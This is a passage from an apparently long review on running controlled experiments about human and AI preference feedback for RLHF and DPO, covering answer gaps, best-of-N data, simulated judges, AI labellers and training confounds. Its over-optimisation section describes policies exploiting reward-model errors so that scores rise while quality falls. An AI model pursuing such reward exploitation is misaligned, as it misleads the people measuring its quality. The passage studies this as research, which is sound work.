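Studies that use AI scores often favour a moderate gap between the two answers' scores. He and colleagues found that gaps of two or three points beat narrower ones by 1.3 points on average and wider ones by 5.4. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected answer two standard deviations below the average score, instead of the worst one available. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared sets of 5,000 pairs and found that those with a one-point gap gave the poorest results, perhaps because the AI judge made more mistakes on them. *DCRM* (2025) adds that paired answers often differ in ways unrelated to the task, so a larger difference is not always useful.

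Judges' mistakes could reconcile some of these results. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, and take the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones in every 100. A judge with a reliability factor of 2 sees every gap as twice as large:

| | Close pairs (gap of 0.5) | Unequal pairs (gap of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 24 | 91 |
| Judge with a reliability factor of 2 | 46 | over 99 |

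The more reliable judge is worth nearly twice as much as the less reliable one on close pairs, but only about a tenth more on unequal pairs. So the best gap between answers may depend on who is judging, and a study that showed only unequal pairs could wrongly suggest that expertise makes no difference. The experiments above can't show whether this holds for human judges. Only Lin and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues on one of their four datasets, trained on human verdicts. The others used AI labels, except that Geng and colleagues mostly used a rule about model size.

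### Answers from the model in training

The source of an answer may matter as much as its quality. Reducing the probability of an answer that the policy would never generate does little good, which is one reason to use on-policy answers, meaning those the policy generated itself. Pan and colleagues tested this by adding on-policy answers to the pairs for 10% of prompts, mainly as rejected answers. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were of the highest quality, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poorer. Using on-policy answers for 20% of prompts gave no further gain.

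The 4.9-point rise is larger than the whole 2.9-point effect of varying the rejected answers' quality, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rejected answers matter little. However, the published procedure makes the policy's answer the chosen one whenever it scores higher, so the rise may not come only from the rejected answers. The reported average quality of the chosen answers did not change, though. The overall score rose, but the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points.

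Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh answers helped with summaries but not with style, and He and colleagues favour pairing one on-policy answer with one from another model. A developer who follows this advice with human judges must keep collecting new verdicts as the policy changes. If two policies are trained this way, their judges will soon be comparing different answers.

### More prompts or more answers?

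A developer with a fixed budget can spread it over many prompts or collect more answers to each. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared the two using prompts from HH-RLHF. Every set contained 48,000 answers. The last column is the average score that a separate reward model gave to a tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

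| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Possible pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 55.2 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 55.9 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 57.5 |

Song and colleagues conclude that adding answers helps more than adding prompts. But the number of possible pairs also tripled, and the extra answers came from two additional models. The best of four answers is also usually better than the best of two. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the top answer, its score still rose from 54.6 to 56.1. A reward model ranked all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could rank four as reliably as two.

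*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that better-written prompts improve the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, which narrows the gap in quality between them and can make the pairs more informative.

Many developers have a model write several answers, $N$ in all, and use the best as the chosen one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that $N$ affects what a reward model learns even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the rejected answer is an ordinary one, drawn separately. Take one answer that is better than 90% of the model's output and another that is better than 60%. The learned gap between their scores is approximately

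$$(N-1)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}$$

This is 0.4 when $N$ is 2 and 2.8 when $N$ is 8, although the judge's opinion of the two answers is the same in both cases. The rejected answer usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one. The two are then not independent, and neither this result nor the formula from Pan and colleagues holds exactly, though Pukdee and colleagues prove that theirs becomes more accurate as $N$ grows.

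A larger $N$ makes the gaps easier to learn, but it concentrates the comparisons on the best answers, so the reward model learns less about middling ones. In a simulation, a large $N$ worked better when there were few pairs, and an $N$ of 2 when there were many. On UltraFeedback prompts, with pairs labeled by another reward model, 2,048 pairs with an $N$ of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with an $N$ of 2. But on a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers to the pool improved the reward model, while adding high-scoring ones made it worse.

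Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when human labels are scarce, but they seem to underestimate the judges' work. They say finding the best of $N$ answers takes $\log_2 N$ comparisons, which is four for 16 answers. But four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament among 16 answers, and the tournament takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs would therefore take 30,720 human verdicts, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs they matched would take. A judge could instead read all 16 answers and pick one, but would still have to read twice as many answers in total as for the 8,192 pairs.

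### When the answers are too alike

Even judges with different preferences cannot express them if the answers they are shown are all similar. Suppose a user tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some judges would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every answer is secular, their choices cannot show this difference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how common the problem is. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers that reflected different values, and had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of those answers covered the preferences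 of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, a judge with traditional values would have had at least one answer reflecting those values to choose only 15% of the time, on average.

The researchers then tested how this affects training. They tuned Llama models on the choices of GPT-4o, which picked whichever answer better fitted a particular value. They kept the judge and prompts the same and varied only the method of producing answers. With ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, the tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. When they instead asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o also evaluated the results, so these figures measure how well the models learned GPT-4o's standard, which may differ from people's.

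Researchers could therefore tune one model on conservatives' verdicts and another on liberals', find no difference between the models, and wrongly conclude that the two groups want the same thing. Ali and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking for some answers written from particular viewpoints.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. A researcher could use these prompts to tune models on different groups' judgments while keeping the prompts and answers the same. The answers would vary enough for the groups to disagree.

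## Can simulated or AI judges answer the question instead?

Hiring new judges for every comparison is expensive, so many researchers have a program or another AI model give the feedback. A simulated judge is easiest to build for a game or robot task with a programmed reward, where it can prefer the clip with the higher total reward, as Christiano and colleagues' synthetic judge did. Because researchers know the true reward, they can give the judge a single fault, keep everything else the same, and measure how much worse the trained software performs.

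### Judges with one fault each

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a perfect judge, Oracle, and five others that each departed from it in one way:

| Judge | How it differs from Oracle |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, so most errors fall on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, however clear the pair |
| Skip | Gives no verdict if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour |
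| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment 22 steps earlier counts about a tenth as much |

They used the judges to train software on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They combined ten runs for each result and reported it as a fraction of the score that software reached when trained on the true reward. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc, which could give wrong verdicts. On the harder walking task, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, which had to name a winner even when the clips were almost equally good. Researchers could easily test with people whether allowing ties helps.

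The design isolates each fault, but any ranking of the faults depends on how large the researcher made each one. No degree of short-sightedness is equivalent to a 10% error rate. If real judges err 3% of the time but forget most of the start of each clip, their forgetting could do more harm than their errors. To choose realistic sizes, researchers would have to measure these faults in people.

### Six forms of feedback from one reward

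Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated different forms of feedback as well as errors. Their ten tasks comprised six simulated bodies learning to move, a robot arm and three driving problems. They trained expert software on the true reward, then cut clips of up to 50 steps from its behaviour at different stages of training, so that the clips varied in quality. For each task they generated about 10,000 pieces of feedback in each form:

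| Form | What the simulated judge supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the clip's total reward |
| Comparison | The better of two clips, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour, which the reward model learned to prefer to random behaviour |
| Correction | The expert's attempt from the same starting point, if it beat the original |
| Description | The average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions |
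| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each form of feedback, then a new agent on each reward model, using five separate datasets. With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on the swimmer. With some forms, agents matched the expert on three tasks, but on others, such as the swimmer and the ant, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Other forms equalled or beat comparisons across the tasks, and the researchers say this challenges the assumption that comparisons are better.

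Part of the advantage of descriptions comes from how Metz and colleagues defined them. Each description gives the numerical reward for a single moment, while a comparison shows only which of two whole clips was better. To give the same feedback, a person would have to put a number on thousands of combinations of joint angles and forces. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect. They also used the same number of pieces of each type of feedback, without equalising the effort of giving them. When they reduced that number, comparisons held up better than ratings and descriptions, although the way they cut the data may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage.

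To add errors, they disturbed the underlying reward with random noise whose spread was

$$\sigma = \beta\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the data and $\beta$ sets the noise level. The simulated judge then preferred whichever clip had the higher disturbed total. With $\beta$ at 0.1, and ignoring a cut-off that kept values within the range, the judge would get a pair wrong 36% of the time if the totals differed by a twentieth of the range. If they differed by half the range, it would err about once in 5,000 pairs. For demonstrations, the researchers shifted the recorded positions and actions instead.

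Descriptions withstood the noise best. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward as the noise grew. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. A learned reward's closeness to the true reward also did not reliably predict how well the policy performed. The humanoid policy came near the expert's level with a learned reward that correlated poorly with the true one, while the ant policy did badly with one that correlated well. So even researchers who know the true reward have to train the policy to find out which feedback works.

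Metz and colleagues also combined the forms of feedback by averaging the six reward models' predictions, or by giving more weight to the more certain predictions. On the half-cheetah, the combination matched the best single form. On the walker, it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse. The combination used about 60,000 pieces of feedback, six times as many as any single form, so matching the best one is weak evidence that mixing helps. In preliminary trials on the half-cheetah, though, mixtures of two forms beat both of their parts as long as neither part was corrections.

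### What a simulated judge leaves out

A simulated judge makes only the errors that its author programmed. Metz and colleagues add noise that flips preferences more often when the two options are close, and they say that it may underestimate human error from misclicks and misunderstandings. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* lists other human behaviours that simulations usually omit, including fatigue, distraction and repeatedly picking the same option to finish sooner. Its authors, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, still want simulations to be a core part of testing because they allow cheap, consistent comparisons of algorithms.

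Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that some forms of feedback are harder for people to give than others, which is a serious problem for comparing forms by simulation. Metz and colleagues applied the same $\beta$ to every form, but as a judge tires, their ratings might become careless long before their choices between two clips do. A programmer could add fatigue to the simulation, but would have to guess how much it affects each form. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this setting.

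Random noise is also a poor imitation of human inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was skewed in particular directions. Excluding highly inconsistent judges changed average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas random errors would largely have cancelled out.

People can disagree with the programmed reward without making an error. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a robot study in which most of the five volunteers sometimes preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. A simulation would count those preferences as mistakes, though they may be what a developer hired people to provide.

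How much this changes the results seems to depend on the task and the algorithm. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports that crowdworkers' labels were competitive with simulated ones in most of its control tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small gap in performance with eight human raters, even though people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar rewards. But in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one algorithm did much worse with simulated judges than with human ones. A researcher who had tested it only in simulation might have discarded it, even though it works well with people.

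### If AI models supply the labels anyway

Many developers now get preference labels from AI models, which could make the quality of human judgements seem less important. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue at a much lower cost. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 65.9 when trained on labels from a model a tenth its size, and 64.4 when trained on the original human labels in HH-RLHF. However, a separate reward model did the scoring, so the result may partly reflect preferences it shares with the labelling model.

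Direct comparisons on the same items can also favour AI judges. *RLHS* (2025) had 30 people judge each of 10 shopping conversations, and a Llama model matched the human majority every time. Ten items is a small test, since a judge that matches the majority three times in four would match it on all ten about 6% of the time. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used a stricter method. It compared an AI judge with each of three people in turn, and the AI judge came closer every time to the average score of the other two people.

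A judge that always gave the average opinion would pass that test easily, because each person's score also reflects their own taste. The test is therefore suitable for questions of fact but misleading when the developer wants to know how opinions vary. *EuroExec* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with human evaluators better than they agreed with each other, but that it also overrated the best models, underrated the worst and failed to reproduce the diversity of human opinion.

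Exaggeration of this kind can affect training even if the AI judge always picks the same winner as most people. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI feedback as biased whenever the AI's probability of preferring an answer differs from the human probability. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time and an AI judge prefers it 90% of the time. Both usually favor A, but the gap between the two answers' scores that best fits the human verdicts is 0.41, while the gap that best fits the AI verdicts is 2.2.

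Sometimes an AI judge picks a different winner than human experts do. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a Qwen model agreed moderately well with experts about whether a literature review covered the right papers. But experts ranked human-written drafts first, while Qwen gave those drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. A gap that large means GPT-5.2's drafts would practically never lose to the human-written ones when Qwen is the judge.

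### People and AI judges working together

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared AI and human checking of public preference pairs. Pairs that AI judges had filtered raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. That looks like a strong case for people, but these people had a great deal of help. In a second experiment, the same annotators worked under three sets of conditions:

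| What the annotators could use | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair as well | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. So there is little evidence that unaided people did better than AI judges, but good evidence that tools and guidance improved the annotators' work. This is one of the few experiments to vary working conditions while keeping the same judges, although it measured only reward models.

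Human judgements can also improve an AI judge. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether messages an AI assistant wrote for a user leaked private details or left out something necessary. The researchers also carefully labelled 60 messages themselves. On leaks, four AI judges' average agreement with the researchers' labels was 0.45, corrected for chance. It rose to 0.54 when the judges could read people's comments on another answer to the same prompt. The crowdworkers' majority vote scored 0.62, but GPT-5.5 reached 0.59 without any human comments, and 60 messages are too few to show which did better.

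The comments made a larger difference when Tamber and colleagues used small models as judges for tuning. Tuning with a judge that had no human comments made the policy worse. When the same kind of judge had the comments in its prompt, tuning raised one 4-billion-parameter policy's share of answers with neither fault from 19.1% to 32.6%. The AI judges that evaluated the result were also given human comments, so they may have been biased towards this method. A stronger judge might have depended less on the comments during tuning.

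### Do users know something that models don't?

A user may know things that no judge can find in the text, such as what they meant to ask or whether the suggested code ran. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real cases in which users had criticised an answer or asked again. They kept only feedback that should apply to anyone with the same question, then had two models revise each answer with and without it. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

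A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini Flash and 54% for Qwen. Ties counted as failures, so guessing would not necessarily score 50%. Training on these verdicts would often reward the answer that had not fixed the user's problem.

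To decide whether a complaint had been resolved, the researchers relied on an AI judge that had read it. This is the weak point, because in real conversations the judge's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was only 0.24. Some of the supposed failures may therefore have been reasonable verdicts.

A second experiment is more reliable, with agreement of 0.81. A model inserted an error into good answers to 500 hard questions, in four ways. Gemini Flash corrected 86.3% of the errors without feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, and 95.6% when the feedback explained the error. When only the revision with feedback had corrected the error, the judge preferred it just 54.6% of the time.

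Yet when the error was almost the only difference between the two answers, an AI judge preferred the original to the damaged one more than 96% of the time. The title's claim that models cannot detect the signal is therefore too strong. But the judge often overlooked these errors when the revisions also differed in other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that it gave too much weight to style.

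In this second experiment, a model inserted an error and then wrote the feedback, which was useful because the model knew where the error was. Real users can also know where an answer is wrong, but a hired judge reading a stranger's question usually doesn't. The study therefore supports collecting feedback from users more than it supports replacing AI judges with crowdworkers. It tested only revisions of single answers and did not train a model on the feedback.

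### Screening in simulation, testing with people

Simulations can show how much damage a given kind of error would do, but measuring how often judges make it requires testing people. Gao and colleagues' experiments with artificial errors suggest that cutting the error rate from 45% to 35% helps much more than cutting it from 20% to 10%. A developer deciding whether to give judges twice as long still needs to know which errors the extra time would remove, and whether fatigue from the longer task would cause new ones.

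Simulated and AI judges can also reduce how many options researchers need to test with people. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used an AI judge to compare many ways of choosing which answers to show, and presents this as a way to run controlled comparisons, not as a full replacement for people. Human judges could then test the few methods that did best. Researchers would need to adjust the training settings again for human feedback, because *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that simulated and human feedback required different settings, even though its simulated judges agreed well with people.

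Whether people are needed depends on which of Coyne's three roles the judges have. An AI model can predict a community's opinions, but a developer has to check the predictions against that community. If a panel's verdict counts because the panel had the authority to decide, even a perfect prediction would lack that authority. AI judges may already be the better choice for facts with checkable answers, especially compared with hurried crowdworkers who miss most errors. People are worth paying to judge such facts only if they have knowledge or tools that the model lacks.

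## What would a controlled comparison have to hold fixed?

Suppose researchers want to know whether judges who spend ten minutes on each pair of answers give better feedback than judges who spend two. They collect verdicts under both time limits, tune a copy of the same policy on each set, and ask other people to compare the tuned models. They can attribute a difference between the models to the time limit only if everything else that affects the models is the same in both conditions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the prompts and answers identical, but a study that tunes policies has to control much more.

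### Judges, prompts and answers

If judges can pick their own time limit, patient people may pick the long one, and the study would then compare patient judges with impatient ones. Assigning people to conditions at random prevents this, apart from chance differences. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets and supplied almost the same number of labels, and the versions differed only in the layout and order of the two questions. People who saw both questions on one screen called 51.6% of tweets offensive, compared with 59.0% for people who judged all their tweets for offensive language before judging any for hate speech.

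Kern and colleagues trained a classifier on each group's labels with ten random seeds. They tested the classifiers on labels pooled from all five groups, averaging accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets. For offensive language, the results ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. The same design would work for preference data, although a tweet classifier is much simpler than a tuned policy.

Researchers can randomly assign a time limit, a set of instructions or a training course, but not a degree in food chemistry. A study of chemists and passers-by can show that the chemists' verdicts produce a better model, but the reason might be their age, pay or interest in the subject rather than their training. Dropout can also make randomly assigned groups differ. If a third of the judges abandon the ten-minute task and a tenth abandon the two-minute one, the people who finish are no longer comparable, so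 researchers need to report who left.

Both groups should work from the same prompts, supplied by the researchers. Judges who write their own prompts bring their interests into the data, as the medical experts do in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example. The answers have to match too, since better answers can easily be mistaken for better judging.

A judge who can't decide may tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so the researchers should shuffle the two answers in each pair and use the same arrangement in both conditions. The sequence of pairs should also match, because judgements can depend on what the judge has just seen, as Metz and colleagues note. Matching the sequence does not match tiredness, which Kern and colleagues suspect lowered the quality of their judges' second batch of 50 labels. After 30 pairs, a judge who spends two minutes on each pair has worked for one hour, while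 a judge who spends ten minutes has worked for five.

A change to the form may affect AI judges and people differently, which is a reason for caution about testing details on AI judges first to save money. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), presenting two labelling questions together lowered the share of items that people labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that language models labelled offensive by 2.7 points.

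### The training run

The two conditions need the same starting policy, since changing it was enough to stop much of the copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. The loss also has to match, and any reward model should start from the same network in both conditions.

The effort spent tuning the training settings also has to be held fixed, which is easy to overlook. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven related algorithms and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared. Two of the algorithms originally had no $\beta$, and adding and tuning one raised their win rates on Reddit summaries by 7 and 43 points. If researchers tune the settings carefully for one kind of feedback and use the defaults for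 the other, they could produce a large difference that has nothing to do with the judges.

### Over-optimisation

The hardest thing to match is how far tuning has gone. A reward model only approximates the judges' preferences. Early in tuning, the policy learns to give answers that score higher and that the judges also prefer. As those improvements run out, further gains in the score come increasingly from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

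Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the judges and defined true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels and used them to tune a policy with reinforcement learning. True quality rose and then fell, following the curve

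$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL distance}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. A larger $a$ makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger $b$ makes it fall sooner. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

Two invented kinds of feedback show why this is a problem for comparisons. Feedback X has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and feedback Y has $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.8$:

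| KL distance | True quality with X | True quality with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 0.36 |
| At each one's own peak | 1.36 (KL of 7.4) | 1.32 (KL of 2.7) |

Y would look better in a study that stopped at a KL distance of 1, and X would look much better in one that stopped at 9, although the two are almost equal at their best. Comparing them at a single checkpoint could therefore be misleading, even if both runs stopped at the same distance.

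Real curves need not cross like this. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, one value of $a$ fitted all the reinforcement-learning runs and only $b$ changed, so the same reward model would give better results at every KL distance above 1. But they used the same judge throughout, and different judges might change both constants. They think that random noise in the reward model mainly slows the initial rise, while its failures on unfamiliar answers cause the later fall. If so, judges who make fewer random errors might make the curve rise faster at first, and judges less impressed by long answers might delay the fall.

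DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar algorithms with seven values of $\beta$ each. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as KL distance grew. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs peaked after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. A study that compares two kinds of feedback by evaluating only the final model after one pass could therefore test one near its peak and the other well past it.

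Researchers can't locate the peak from the usual training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between win rates and either the training loss or the share of pairs that the policy's implicit scores ordered correctly. Using the same KL penalty in both conditions isn't enough either, because runs with the same penalty can end at different distances. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve quality at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

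The peak probably also moves with the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance allowed. A limited set of comparisons contains limited information about which answers are best. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further tuning has no more of that information to use and risks exploiting errors.

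Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each smaller reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and they recorded its result at its own peak. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation, plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. The study did not use human preferences or tune a policy, so the exact formula may not carry over. It seems much safer to conclude that more feedback supports more tuning, which Gao and colleagues also found.

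A fair comparison would therefore use several penalty strengths in each condition, save checkpoints during training, and plot quality against KL distance. Comparing the curves at the same distance shows which feedback improves the policy more for a given amount of change, and comparing their peaks shows which can produce the better model. The researchers should use one set of evaluations to find each peak and another to measure its quality, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high.

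Aouad and colleagues also ran a well-controlled test of noise. They drew labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, and kept the starting network, the sequence of comparisons and the evaluation answers the same. Researchers could compare two sets of human verdicts in the same way.

### Quantity, filtering and final judges

Both conditions need enough labels for a difference between them to show. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained did little better than guessing, whatever their size, so two kinds of feedback would look equally useless. Repeating the labels doesn't make up for a shortage. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantial improvement.

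Even if two conditions start with the same pairs, filtering can leave them with different ones. Suppose the researchers drop every pair on which judges disagree, and this removes 10% of the pairs from the ten-minute condition and 40% from the two-minute one (invented figures). The two-minute condition now has fewer and easier pairs. To compare how useful the two sets of verdicts are on the same pairs, the researchers could drop a pair from both conditions if judges disagree on it in either. If they instead want to know which whole process works better, they could filter each condition separately and accept the difference in size.

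The same filter can also remove different kinds of labels from different datasets. In *PrefMoE*, a reward model that filtered out suspicious labels averaged 62.5% success on five simulated robot-arm tasks, and a simple one without the filter averaged 62.7%. The researchers think the filter mostly discarded close pairs and few mislabelled ones. If the judges were careful, such a filter might discard their most useful labels.

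The people who evaluate the tuned models should come from neither training group and should not know which model wrote which answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a high reward-model score is not enough without held-out human judgements. New evaluators can still share a bias with one of the groups. Kern and colleagues checked for this by testing every classifier on every group's labels, and found that classifiers did no better on labels from the condition they were trained on. In the time experiment, some evaluators would get two minutes and others ten, and all would compare the same models.

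### Equal labels or equal cost

Some of these controls conflict. Suppose a specialist earns $40 an hour and makes 6 judgements in that time, while a crowdworker earns $15 and makes 30. With these invented figures, a researcher can equalise the number of labels or the money spent:

| | Specialists | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per judgement | $6.67 | $0.50 |
| Equal labels | 3,000 for $20,000 | 3,000 for $1,500 |
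| Equal cost | 3,000 for $20,000 | 40,000 for $20,000 |

Equal labels answer the question of whether a specialist's verdict is worth more than a crowdworker's. Equal cost answers the question of whom a developer should hire. Specialists could easily win the first contest and lose the second. If the possible gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, then 40,000 labels would support a gain only 15% larger than 3,000 labels of the same quality. The specialists' verdicts would need to be better, but not thirteen times better. (The curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted also has a constant term, so 15% is only a rough guide.)

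Giving crowdworkers and specialists the same budget makes it harder to have them judge the same answers. The 40,000 crowd verdicts could cover 40,000 different pairs, but then the model trained on them also has more prompts and answers to learn from. Or 13 crowdworkers could judge each of the specialists' 3,000 pairs. If each crowdworker is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 13 is right 87% of the time, more often than a single specialist who is right 80% of the time. But if most of them are misled by the same confident tone, extra votes won't correct the error.

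One set of crowd labels can serve both the equal-label and the equal-cost comparisons. The researchers could buy all 40,000 crowd verdicts, then train on the full set and on random subsets of 3,000 and 10,000. The 3,000 subset gives the equal-label comparison, and the full set gives the equal-cost one. The 10,000 subset helps to show how many crowd verdicts match the specialists' 3,000, which is useful to a developer who pays different wages. Prices should include recruiting and training the labelers and any rejected work, which can cost far more for one group than the other.

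### Fresh answers

If each tuned policy writes the answers for the next round, the two groups of raters judge identical answers only in the first round. After that, a difference between the models may come from the answers as well as the judging. A single round is enough to compare how useful the two sets of judgments are on the same material. More rounds are needed to find out which way of collecting feedback ends with the better model, which matters to a developer who collects feedback repeatedly.

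The two designs can disagree. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh labels at regular intervals. Over a total distance $d$, using $k$ rounds instead of one adds

$$b\, d \ln k$$

to true quality. This helps most when $b$ is large, meaning that the feedback leads to early over-optimisation. At a KL distance of 9, the invented feedback X scored 1.35 and Y scored 0.96. Splitting the same distance into two rounds raises X to 2.39 and Y to 2.63, so Y goes from well behind to ahead. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up, neither of which the researchers tested. Still, a one-round study could exaggerate the harm of feedback whose flaws appear only after a lot of tuning.

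A compromise is to pool new answers from both policies and have both groups judge all of them. The groups would still judge the same answers, but each policy would lose some of the benefit of on-policy answers, because about half of the answers it learned from would come from the other policy.

### The same settings or the best settings

Using identical training settings for every condition may favour one of them. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model on human comparisons from Anthropic, in which the two answers were often close. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they widened the gap between the answers by replacing the rejected ones with answers from another model, a higher $\beta$ helped. If researchers had compared the two sets of pairs at only one $\beta$, the result could have depended on which $\beta$ they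 chose. This may be another reason why studies of close and unequal pairs conflict.

In the time experiment, the pairs are the same, but one group's verdicts may be noisier and need a different $\beta$ or learning rate. Keeping the settings the same shows what would happen if a developer swapped the feedback in an existing system and changed nothing else. Tuning each condition separately shows how good a model each kind of feedback can produce, but then the settings also differ between conditions. Each condition should at least get the same number of tuning runs over the same range of settings, since more runs give more chances of a lucky result.

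Researchers sometimes tune only one condition. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tried five learning rates for ordinary DPO on one dataset, then used the best rate for two versions that sorted or selected the examples. This probably favoured ordinary DPO, so a win for the selected examples would be more convincing, but a tie would be hard to interpret.

### When the form needs its own loss

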